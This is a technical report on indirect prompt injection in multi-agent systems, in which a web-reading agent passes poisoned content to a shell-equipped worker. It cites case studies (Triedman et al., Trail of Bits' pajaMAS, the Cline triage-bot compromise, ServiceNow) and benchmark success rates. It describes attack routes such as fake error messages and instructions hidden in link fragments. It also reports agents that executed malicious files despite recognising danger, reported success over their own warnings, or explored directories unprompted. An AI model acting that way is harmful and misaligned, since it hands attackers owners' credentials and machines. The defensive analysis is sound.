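# Security of containerised AI agents: when untrusted web content reaches an agent with shell access

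## What system is being defended, and what does the attacker control?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools it can call. The model only takes in and produces text, so a surrounding program carries out its tool requests, such as fetching a page, writing a file or running a command, and adds each result to the model's next input. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of another request. People use agents to research questions, maintain code, sort mail and run scheduled chores, and many send instructions through an ordinary messaging app. The security problem arises because some of the text in the loop comes from strangers, while one of the tools may be a shell, the command line through which a program can read, change or delete whatever its user account can access.

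On each turn, the model reads only its context window, a limited span of text that holds the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request, the earlier conversation and the results of tool calls. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a practitioner's guide on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, describes this text as one growing document to which the owner adds text, the model adds whatever best continues it, and tools add their results. Fetching a web page adds its text to the same document.

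Many owners run each agent in a container, an isolated process environment that can access only the files and networks it is given. The container shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the host computer. A mount is a host directory made visible inside the container, and it can be read-only or writable. A container restricts what a process can access but does not affect what the model reads. *Agentic AI and Security* gives the example of a tool that fetches issues from a bug tracker, which will still deliver an issue written by an attacker when it runs inside a container.

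### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Web developers faced a similar problem decades ago with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a carelessly written site passes them to the database, which executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the values, so the database engine can never interpret a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) warns engineers that there may never be an equally complete fix for language models. The developer's instructions and the untrusted web page reach the model as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model predicts the next token from all of them.

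Model developers label each span of text with a role, such as system, user or tool result, and train the model to give some roles more weight than others. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that this training cannot guarantee that the model will separate commands from data, because nothing in its input records where text came from in a form that an attacker cannot forge. They state as a theorem that if a system separates commands from data by content alone, some attacker-written text will pass as a command with non-zero probability. They only sketch the proof, and the probability could be one in two or one in a billion. They accept that training can reduce it.

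They also observe that an attacker can copy role markers into a web page, because the markers are themselves tokens. This supporting point is weaker in practice. According to *Prompt injection*, a page in the manual of the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, the framework strips common markers from outside content, and hosted providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do their own filtering. The broader argument still holds, because Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the speaker more by the style of the text than by its role label.

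Researchers can roughly measure how well a model separates instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) gave a formal definition of this separation for models that answer a single prompt, and a proxy measure that needs no access to the model's internals. *ASIDE* (2025) describes the procedure. The tester takes pairs of an instruction and some data (9,160 in the standard set) and inserts an unrelated instruction, the probe, in either the instruction part or the data part. A model scores well if it carries out the probe when it is in the instruction part but not when it is in the data part. This is a mild test because the probes are fixed and each trial covers one exchange, whereas an agent may work for an hour on text that an adversary has tuned.

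Attackers exploit the missing separation through prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. Willison, who coined it, complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that people now confuse it with jailbreaking, in which the attacker is the user, who talks a model into producing content that its maker forbids. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim of an attacker who has planted instructions in content that the agent reads while working for the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) named the indirect form and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, when most discussion assumed that attacks came from the user. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV so that the recruiter's scoring model will approve it.

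### A reader, a worker and a gateway

Suppose the owner of a small software project runs two agents on one machine, each in its own container. One agent, the reader, searches the web and fetches pages but has no shell. The other, the worker, has a shell and a mounted workspace, the directory with the project's code. A third program, the gateway, contains no model and runs on the host, outside both containers. It connects the owner's chat channels to the agents and carries messages between them.

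| | Tools | Files | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | web search, web fetch, send message | its own scratch folder | the open web; through the gateway, the worker and the owner's chats |
| Worker | shell, file read and write, send message | the workspace, mounted writable | outbound network, for packages and code hosting; through the gateway, the reader and the owner's chats |
| Gateway (a host program, not an agent) | starts containers, delivers messages | configuration, chat logins, message queue | the chat services; both agents |

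In an ordinary job, the owner might tell the worker in the chat that a library has a new version and ask it to upgrade the project. The worker asks the reader what changed. The reader fetches the release notes and a couple of blog posts and sends back a summary, which the worker relies on when it edits files and runs commands. Even though nobody has been careless, whoever wrote one of those blog posts has had some influence over an agent with a shell.

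OpenClaw and NanoClaw are real systems of this kind. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes OpenClaw as a gateway that connects more than fifteen external surfaces, most of them messaging platforms, to a model with shell, file and browser tools. It was released in November 2025 as Clawdbot, renamed Moltbot after a trademark dispute, and renamed OpenClaw in January 2026. NanoClaw is a smaller self-hosted assistant that runs each agent in its own Docker container and lets agents delegate work to one another. NanoClaw's makers contrast its container isolation with OpenClaw's "application-level checks", but they are promoting their own product. The two systems differ mainly in their defaults, because OpenClaw can also run tools in a container if the owner enables this.

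Real systems also divide the reader from the worker. NanoClaw's *Build a multi-agent team* shows users how to create a "researcher" that searches the web and reports to a parent agent. OpenClaw recommends this division as a protection. An agent without tools summarises untrusted content, and the summary is then passed to the main agent. This helps somewhat because it keeps the raw page out of the context window of the agent with the shell, but the advice doesn't specify what the summary may contain. Many owners will also have a less strict setup, because on a fresh NanoClaw install a single agent can both search the web and run code.

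### The attacker, the assets and the goals

The attacker can only write a web page, document or chat message that one of the agents will read. Chat messages are available to the attacker only where the gateway passes on messages from people other than the owner, as it may in a group. The attacker has no account on the host, on the gateway or with any of the owner's services, and has no code running on the host. The attacker also cannot change the model's weights, standing instructions or settings, or see its context window. We assume that the owner is honest and that the gateway works as its developers intended. Bhattarai and Vu use much the same threat model, in which an adversary influences what the agent reads and wants it to take an action that the owner's policy would forbid.

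This attacker is weak but may know the system well, because anyone can install OpenClaw or NanoClaw, rent a commercial model and practise attacks privately. David C suggests that defenders watch for failed tool calls, reasoning that an attacker will need several tries to refine an attack. An attacker who has practised will probably cause fewer failed calls, which would give defenders less warning.

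The threat model excludes two stronger adversaries, one who persuades the owner to install a malicious plugin and one who exploits a bug in the gateway's own code. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 121 concerned the gateway's connection interface, 11 concerned the agent's context window, and one concerned communication between agents. The last two counts don't show that those areas are safe, because OpenClaw's maintainers usually close a report without action if it shows prompt injection alone, with no bypass of a policy, login or sandbox. Advisory counts therefore measure faults in the code, which attacks through content don't require.

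The owner has four things to protect: credentials, files, the host machine and contacts. The credentials include the keys and tokens for code hosting, chat services and the model provider. The files are the workspace and any notes the agents keep between sessions. The host matters because it holds the rest of the owner's work and data on that machine. The contacts are the people and groups who will trust a message because it comes from the owner's assistant.

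The attacker may want to steal data, run commands, impersonate the owner or the agent to the contacts, or persist by leaving something behind that outlasts the session. OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a case of persistence in its entry *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*. OpenClaw kept a list of settings that the model was not allowed to change, but the list omitted some settings added later. A prompt-injected model with access to the owner-only gateway tool could therefore make lasting changes to settings that governed command execution or credential forwarding.

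### Taint, sources, sinks and the confused deputy

Three terms from program analysis, which examines code to find out what it can do, are useful here. A source is a point where outside data enters a program. A sink is an operation where that data can do harm, such as a database query or a shell command. Taint is a mark the analyst attaches to data from a source and to everything the program computes from it. The analyst then looks for any path by which tainted data reaches a sink without first going through a step that makes it safe. In the example, the reader's web fetch is a source and the worker's shell is a sink.

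An analyst can trace tainted data through a conventional program one assignment at a time, but not through a model, where any word in the context window may affect any word of the output. The cautious course is therefore to treat the whole agent as tainted. Once the reader has read one outside page, everything it writes afterwards is tainted, including its summaries and its notes to itself, and the worker becomes tainted when it reads one of those summaries. David C passes on a similar rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of any party whose information it processes. Applied literally, the rule would take away the worker's shell as soon as it opened the reader's first message, which is safe but leaves the worker unable to do its job.

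The worker is a confused deputy, an older term for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The worker is allowed to run commands in its container, so the operating system treats a command it runs for the attacker as authorised. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or bypass an access control. David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should work on reducing the likelihood and impact of the confusion. The example contains two deputies in a row. The reader has the authority to message the worker, and the worker has the authority to run commands, so an attacker who wants the shell needs the reader only to reach the worker.

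### The lethal trifecta, and what a shell adds

Willison's "lethal trifecta", the best-known rule of thumb for agents, is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He warns that an agent with all three will let an attacker take the data. *Agentic AI and Security* describes such a case. A company copied support tickets from the public into its internal tracker, and an employee's agent read them. In one ticket, an attacker asked the agent to find login tokens and post them in a public comment.

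The rule has worked well for predicting theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found the weakness, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outgoing path. Removing any one of the three elements stops the theft.

A system with several agents can combine private data, untrusted content and external communication even when no single agent has all three. For example, a reader agent may have untrusted content and external communication but no private data worth taking, while a worker agent has private files and an outbound network connection but never opens a web page. An owner who checks each agent separately will find only two elements in each and may conclude that the system is safe. But if the reader can pass web content to the worker, the worker has all three. The check therefore has to cover the system's topology, meaning the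 graph of agents and the routes by which content can pass between them.

The trifecta also covers little besides theft, which is a serious limit when the agent has a shell. If the worker has no network connection and its workspace holds nothing confidential, only one of the three elements remains. An injected instruction can still delete the workspace, alter a build script that the owner will later run on another computer outside any container, or plant text in the agent's stored notes. NanoClaw's *Security model* warns that such text will shape every later session of that group of agents. Bhattarai and Vu widen the third element from communication to "external action capability", which includes changing databases and writing to persistent memory. Their version covers more of this harm, but it still requires access to privileged data, which an injected command does not need in order to delete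 a directory.

### Assuming that the injection succeeds

NanoClaw's *Security model* assumes that "prompt injection eventually succeeds" and that from then on the agent acts as if the attacker had written its instructions. OpenClaw's maintainers similarly advise owners to design the system so that a manipulated model can do only limited damage.

A defender who assumes the injection succeeds can largely work out what a fully compromised agent could do from its configuration, by treating every tool, file and route as the attacker's own. Relying on prevention instead means estimating how likely a given page is to fool a given model, and that probability changes with every model release and every new attack. In the example, a compromised reader lets the attacker make web requests, use a scratch folder, and message the worker and the owner. A compromised worker lets the attacker run any command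 the container permits, access every file in the workspace, use any credentials the worker has, and post in the owner's chats. David C measures impact in the same way, as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

The assumption may be too pessimistic as a forecast. OpenClaw's manual reports that frontier models have become substantially more resistant, and it treats choosing a strong model as the first and easiest layer of defence, but it keeps hard limits for anything whose loss the owner could not accept. This combination seems right, because a more resistant model makes successful attacks less frequent but no less harmful, and an agent that reads thousands of pages gives attackers many attempts.

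Acting on this assumption limits the worker's usefulness more than the reader's. The reader needs few privileges, so the owner loses little by removing the rest. Every restriction on the worker makes it less useful, and an attacker can still exploit the abilities that remain. NanoClaw's *Security model* states that "anything the agent can legitimately do, it can do while manipulated." It also advises keeping an agent that deals with strangers away from the code repository and the deployment credentials. The owner in the example has followed that advice in almost every respect, by giving the two agents separate containers and files and giving the reader no shell. The only path left open is the messages that the reader sends to the worker.

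## How does text on a web page become a command in another agent's shell?

Suppose that an attacker wrote one of the blog posts that the reader will find during the library upgrade in the running example. The post describes the new version accurately but adds an unnecessary setup step that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The text reaches the worker's shell in six steps, and along the way the system loses some information about where the text came from.

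1. The owner asks the worker, in the chat, to upgrade the project. The gateway knows which account sent the message, so nothing about its origin is missing yet. The request is loose, though. It authorises whatever the upgrade requires without settling whose word counts on that question.
2. The worker asks the reader what changed and what the project must do about it. The reader receives only this paraphrase, so it can't separate the owner's wishes from the worker's additions.
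3. The reader searches the web and fetches the attacker's post. The fetch tool returns the text along with its address, so the reader could still name the site. But such tools usually reduce a page to plain text, which removes the layout that helps a person tell an official notice from a comment or an advertisement.
4. The reader writes its report, merging the post and the genuine release notes into one list of things to do. The false step is now one item among several true ones, in the reader's own wording. Even if the reader lists its sources at the end, the worker can't tell which source supports which item.
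5. The gateway delivers the report, labelled as a message from the reader. The label correctly identifies the sender but gives no hint of the blogger. The worker treats the list as the answer to its own question and adds the steps to its plan.
6. The worker runs the command. The operating system attributes the process to the worker's account, and the worker's log shows a setup command in the middle of an upgrade that the owner requested. Neither record mentions the blog post.

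The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses "provenance loss" for the removal of information about where content came from, and "laundering" for cases where the content then appears to have more authority than its origin justifies. The claim itself may stay word for word the same. Provenance loss does not require an attacker. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that ordinary summarisers sometimes drop the warning that a claim is unverified, and that memory compressors often do.

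### Why the worker is easier to deceive than the reader

The reader agent receives the attacker's text as the result of a web fetch, next to an unfamiliar address. Developers train models to give little weight to instructions in that position, but the worker agent receives the same content as a reply from an agent it asked for help. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) identifies implicit trust between agents as a main risk in chains of retrieval, analysis and execution agents, because one agent may accept another's summary without checking what authority it has.

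The reader also improves the attacker's writing. A malicious page may contain odd formatting, false urgency or a clumsy imitation of a system message, and a competent summary replaces these with plain, helpful sentences. If Ye and colleagues' finding that style outweighs role labels also holds for relayed messages, a well-written report will seem to the worker to come from a legitimate participant in the job.

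The role label may not help either, because model interfaces commonly have no role for another agent. A framework has to deliver the reader's message under an existing role, often the user role, which also carries the owner's requests.

*Compaction Laundering* (2026) measured a similar effect in coding agents, which summarise their own history when it grows too long. The researchers planted an instruction to leave one directory alone, gave the resulting summary to a fresh agent as its memory, and set a task that required editing a file in that directory. In 48 trials of each version, the agent's plan avoided the file 98% of the time when the user had given the instruction, 92% when it had come from a tool's output, and 6% when nobody had given it. The summary had removed nearly all the practical difference between an instruction from the user and one from a tool's output. However, the planted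 instruction only asked the agent to refrain from something, and an agent would probably be more likely to resist a request to run an unfamiliar program.

### How a reader can pass on an attack without obeying it

The reader has no shell and can't carry out the false setup step, but the attacker only needs it to report the step. When the worker asks what the upgrade requires, a reader that reports the page accurately will answer that users should run a certain command first. It may quote the command exactly, because a paraphrase could introduce a mistake. A tester who checks whether the page diverted the reader from its task will find nothing wrong, since the reader did what the worker asked.

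Filtering the report for suspicious phrases may not help. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), which is about agents' stored notes, observes that an attack can survive the removal of every explicit injection phrase, because the harm comes from the unearned authority the content has gained. A filter can delete an order to ignore earlier instructions, but nothing obvious marks an installation step as suspicious in an answer about installation.

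A more suspicious reader agent might add a warning, which will often help. But if the warning quotes the command, the worker still receives it, and the outcome depends on how the worker treats the warning.

### What happened when researchers attacked real frameworks

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that relies on this kind of honest reporting. The malicious file or page is written to look like an error message stating that the system can display the contents only by running them as a program. The agent that opened the file passes the error to an orchestrator, the agent that decides which agent acts next. To finish the user's task, the orchestrator sends the file to the agent that executes code.

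Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content that agents produce, from metadata, such as the status reports and error messages that guide the next step. Their attack uses the metadata. An orchestrator would be nearly useless if it ignored errors, but reacting to them lets an outsider influence which agent acts next.

They tested three open-source frameworks with few changes to the default settings. In AutoGen, they compared an orchestrator that keeps a written record of the task, one that doesn't, and a fixed order of turns. In CrewAI, they used the default orchestrator, and in MetaGPT, they used an agent that runs code in a notebook. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only the OpenAI models worked with CrewAI.

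The user's request was always harmless, typically to show what a file or web page contained. The researchers delivered the attack as a local text file, a web page that led to a download, a page that also held the malicious code, or a screenshot with no machine-readable text. They also filmed themselves reading the attack aloud, and the video occasionally worked. They wrote three styles of false error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times.

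In most runs the payload was undisguised code for a reverse shell, a program that gives a remote attacker a command line on the victim's machine. The researchers modified the code-executing agent to write a marker to a file instead of running the payload. For comparison, they also tested the systems with harmless files, direct requests for the malicious action, and three injection templates from earlier research. They tested the theft of personal data on CrewAI as well, because a container does not protect the data inside it. The attacks often worked, and they worked every time with some combinations of model and orchestrator.

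In some of the logged runs, the attack also succeeded even though an agent had recognised the danger. In one CrewAI run, the orchestrator reasoned that executing the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It created a dummy file and read that, then noticed that this wasn't what the user wanted, so it went back to the original file and ran it. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent then wrote a reverse shell, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code executor ran it. In several other CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code.

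In these runs, one agent objected in its output, but no rule in the system halted execution in response. Triedman and colleagues don't count how often this happened, and all four models are now old, so the cases are better evidence of how this happens than of how often it happens today. The running example has even fewer chances for an objection to matter, because the same worker decides what to do next and does it.

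In one AutoGen run, the user asked about a harmless file that shared a directory with several malicious files. After finishing the task, the system explored the directory on its own, found one of the malicious files and executed it.

### Four variants of the attack

The security company Trail of Bits rebuilt the attack with Google's Agent Development Kit in a set of demonstrations called pajaMAS. The company's *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* describes an orchestrator that delegates work to a web-surfing agent and a code-executing agent. The demonstrations show that each route exists but do not include success rates.

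In the direct relay, the user asks for a summary of a page, the orchestrator assigns the task to the web surfer, and the page induces the web surfer to pass the attacker's code to the code executor. In the running example, the reader would be sending the worker a message that nobody requested. A gateway could detect this because the worker had asked for information and received a task instead. A false item in a report that the worker did request would be much harder for the gateway to detect.

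In another demonstration, the web surfer has a malicious tool whose name suggests that it cleans up search results. The agent uses the tool because of its name, and when certain content appears, the tool adds an instruction to the agent's response. This attack is outside the threat model here because someone has to install the tool, but it still matters for diagnosis. The worker would receive the same kind of poisoned report, but a filter on web pages would miss the instruction because the tool adds it after the fetch.

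In the cycle demonstration, each agent can create input for the other, because the code executor can publish web pages and the web surfer can read them and call the code executor. A first page leads the code executor to set up a second page, which gives the web surfer a standing preference to pass any code it later encounters to the code executor. The user's next request, about an unrelated page, then triggers the attack again. Our reader and worker could form the same loop through the public web if the worker pushed text to a code-hosting site and the reader later fetched it.

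In the last variant, the attacker puts the instruction in a link, in the part after the hash sign that browsers normally use to decide where to scroll. The page behind the link can be harmless, because an agent reads the whole address as text. Trail of Bits gave the web surfer a second model to screen web content, but the link got past it because the address arrived in the user's request and the model screened only content from websites. A link in the reader's report could get past such screening in the same way if the worker sent it back with a request to open it, because the attacker's words would then reach the reader as part of the worker's request.

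### Cline, December 2025 to February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding assistant whose makers have announced five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an automated job on GitHub in which Anthropic's Claude read every new issue and drafted a response. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and the job copied the issue's title into the prompt for Claude, which could run shell commands.

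According to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the triage job could read the GitHub repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change any code. However, it shared a build cache, which stores files to speed up later jobs, with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who could run commands in the triage job could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine entries, then save altered files under the same names. The nightly job would load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the tokens for publishing Cline.

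The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, as he recounts in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). He tried several more times to reach the company, got no substantive reply, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable job within half an hour. But when it replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool, and left the exposed one active.

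Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched archived GitHub records and found that someone else had attacked the bot through an injected issue title on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's publication. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably copied the method from a test repository that Khan had left public. On 17 February, an unknown party used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool, which installed OpenClaw on the user's machine without asking. The release stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline describes the payload as benign, but OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the release as malicious code.

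The link between the January issue and the stolen token is inferred, because the attacker deleted the script that the issue pointed to and Bargury couldn't recover it. Khan saw signs of a poisoned cache in nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, but thought it unclear whether the intruder had come in through the triage bot. The dates and the matching technique make the bot the most likely route.

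The untrusted text reached the triage bot, which had its own shell, so the attack began as an ordinary one on a single agent. The valuable privileges belonged to the nightly release job, which contained no language model but shared a build cache with the bot. Anyone who reviewed only the bot's GitHub permissions would have seen read access to a public repository and little reason to worry.

### ServiceNow, November 2025

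ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal records, and its Now Assist product adds agents that work on those records. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, showed how a ticket could make one of these agents act against its owner. The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings in November.

Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's stock agents where only an administrator could use them. The categoriser reads and summarises tickets, and the record manager can read, create and change records. He then set up a low-privileged user who could create tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, he wrote a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent that read it to copy in the text of a ticket the user couldn't read, with the help of other agents if necessary.

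When the administrator ran the categoriser on the ticket, it called the record manager, and the confidential text appeared in a ticket that the low-privileged user could open. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records.

In this case, the categoriser was tainted and the record manager was privileged. The record manager had even more privilege because Now Assist agents normally act with the rights of whoever started the conversation. ServiceNow's default settings connected the two by putting agents that share a channel into one team and making them discoverable to each other, often without the customer noticing. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during the tests. ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended this behaviour, and clarified its documentation.

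The weakness is not known to have harmed anyone, and MIT's AI Agent Index classes the report as risk research, not an incident. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, but ServiceNow's confirmation leaves little doubt that the attack route was real. According to AppOmni, the attack works only when the tools run without a person's approval, so customers can block it by requiring approval for changes to records.

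### Is this just prompt injection with an extra step?

It is fair to call all of this ordinary indirect prompt injection. Trail of Bits calls the attack a variant of prompt injection. Triedman and colleagues argue that theirs is a different kind of attack, mainly because three older prompt injection templates almost never got the same systems to run malicious code. That comparison shows only that a false error message worked better than those templates. The message was still an instruction that an outsider had planted in content, which fits the usual definition of indirect prompt injection.

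The relay through a second agent appears to continue an existing trend toward longer attack chains. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) arranges known incidents by date and finds that attacks have grown from short exploits in 2023 into campaigns with as many as five stages, some of which move from one system to another.

Because of the extra step, even if both agents pass their separate tests, the owner has learned little about how they behave together. A reader that never follows an injected instruction may still report a false installation step, and a worker that refuses every direct request for malicious code may still run that step as part of an upgrade.

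Dividing the work between a reader and a worker also separates the evidence from the authority to act. The reader, which can do little harm, sees the suspicious page and passes a tidy report to the worker, which can do great harm. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, states a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. That is too pessimistic for a chain like this one, because a filter that catches the page at the reader stops everything that follows, but the worry is justified for whatever the filter misses.

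Reading the agents' messages afterwards may not reveal the problem. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) tested agents with a small, coordinated set of real comments from the social network Threads. The comments shifted the judgement of the agent that saw them and of agents further down the chain, yet the agents almost never restated the claims. Keeping the comments out of the later agents' context cut the shift by 54% over two handoffs but did not eliminate it. The experiment measured opinions, whereas a shell command has to appear somewhere in the text and is therefore easier for an auditor to find. The auditor may still find nothing that explains why the worker trusted one package over another.

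Deciding when to intervene also becomes harder. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) staged attacks on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in which injected content passed through files, tool calls, memory and delegated work before the harmful action, while the user's task still went ahead. The runs mixed normal steps with steps that advanced the attack, so a reviewer could establish that a run had been compromised without knowing which pending action should have been stopped.

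The handoff also gives the defender another place to put a control. Trail of Bits recommends attaching a record of origin to each input, extending it at every handoff, and having ordinary code outside the model block forbidden transitions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) applies a similar idea to tool calls. For each value in a call, it traces which earlier calls supplied that value and measures the longest unbroken chain of untrusted retrievals behind it. It treats a chain of two or more as the signature of a laundered injection.

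Such tracing is difficult when a model has rewritten the text in between, because no exact copy of the original remains. If the gateway also logs the reader's fetches, it can keep a coarser record by marking the next report after a fetch as tainted, without analysing the report's text.

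## How often do these attacks succeed?

Published success rates for these attacks range from about 0.1% to 100%. Much of the spread comes from what the testers counted as success, which models they used and how many tries they gave the attacker.

### Whole pipelines, tested with older models

The highest success rates are also the oldest. In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues reported a 100% success rate with some combinations of model and orchestrator. They counted an attack as successful only if the code-executing agent reached the point of running the payload, and they did not adjust their attack texts to each system's replies.

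*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports a 31% success rate for injection through messages between agents, the figure that seems to fit the running example best. Paul and Nandy built a pipeline of six agents to analyse financial filings. The agents had standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests, and the baseline system had no other defence. Paul and Nandy listed 14 routes of attack and prepared 50 payloads for each, reworking the ones that failed in early rounds. They counted an attack as successful if the targeted agent did something outside its permitted scope.

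Four of the 14 attack routes run through messages between agents. The success rate was 36% when one agent's reply carried instructions to another, 34% when a message imitated system formatting, 28% when long replies crowded out the receiver's instructions, and 26% when the attack changed who delegated work to whom. The unweighted average of these four rates is 31%. Attacks through tool outputs, such as a poisoned document, averaged 43%.

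Paul and Nandy tested every route on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported only the highest of the three rates for each route. The 31% is therefore an average of worst cases, and all three models may have scored lower overall. The samples are also small. With 50 independent payloads, a measured rate of 36% is compatible with a true rate of about 24% to 50%, and payloads built from shared templates provide less information than independent ones.

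The 31% also appears to cover only part of the chain. Paul and Nandy define the poisoned reply as one from an agent that is already compromised, so their 36% for that route is closer to the chance that a worker obeys a bad report than to the chance that a web page reaches the worker's shell.

### Current models, tested one at a time

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures. These rates come from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the benchmark in its system card for Claude Opus 5 because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. The 0.1% rate is therefore partly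 the result of an easy test.

The replacement, also from Gray Swan, uses 1,130 attacks that people found in a competition and that worked across several models. Across 28 scenarios, they are meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or destroying files. Against Opus 5, Anthropic measured a 0.2% chance of success on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, the newer model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported.

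Gray Swan has since started its own public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, puts the rate of success within 15 attacks at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The Nvidia model is open, meaning anyone can download and run it, and open models generally did worse. An owner who hosts such a model to save money or keep data on their own hardware may face a much larger risk than the figures for Claude suggest.

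Anthropic's adaptive tests are more demanding. In the coding test, which most resembles the worker's job, an automated attacker called Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and Shade succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In the browser test, which is closer to the reader's job, attacks by professional testers were tried ten times in each of 129 environments. They succeeded in 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5.

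| Source and date | Models | Trials | Attacker | Success means | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triedman and colleagues, March 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and smaller versions | ten per combination of settings | fixed texts | malicious code reaches execution | up to 100% |
| Paul and Nandy, 2026 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B (highest reported) | 200 payloads over four message routes | payloads refined, then fixed | an agent acts outside its scope | 31% |
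| Anthropic, July 2026, Gray Swan set | Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks, 28 scenarios | fixed attacks chosen because they transfer | a harmful, irreversible action | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Anthropic, July 2026, coding | Claude Opus 5 | 8,000 attempts, 40 scenarios | trained on these scenarios against earlier models | the model follows the injected instruction | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
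| Anthropic, July 2026, browser | Claude Opus 5 | 1,290 attempts, 129 environments | professional testers | a program in the environment confirms the injection | 3.7% of attempts, 11 of 129 environments |

The figures for Claude in this table are for the model without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products.

### Why 31% and 0.1% don't contradict each other

Paul and Nandy tested a pipeline of 2024 models and mostly measured what happened after a malicious message had entered it. Anthropic tested a single 2026 model reading outside content. Even if both results are right, they don't show how often a worker agent obeys a reader agent when both run on current models.

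How often attacks succeed can depend more on the test than on the model's general quality. On the Gray Swan set, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. In the browser test, almost 30% of single attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5. An owner who chose the reader's model by its Gray Swan score would have picked Mythos 5, despite its much worse result in the browser.

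Comparisons over time are also unreliable. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In the July coding test, the newer Opus 4.8 failed on 7% of attempts with extended thinking and 17% without it. Opus 4.8 may be weaker, but a stronger attacker and harder scenarios more likely explain the difference.

A fixed set of attacks measures resistance only to known attacks, and developers can train against it. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and it trained a model to invent new attacks. OpenAI's published scores need the same caution. VentureBeat noted that the company's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services, and gave a robustness score, where higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores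 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays a similar score for the later GPT-6 Sol. That score implies a failure rate of 2.87%, but readers can't compare this with Anthropic's figure without knowing the attacks used and the number of tries.

Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, since a real attacker rarely knows the target deployment and risks detection with every attempt. This is less reassuring for a self-hosted assistant, because an attacker can practise on one in private. Shade was also at a disadvantage in the coding test, because Gray Swan had trained it against earlier models rather than Opus 5. An attacker who trained against Opus 5 might do better.

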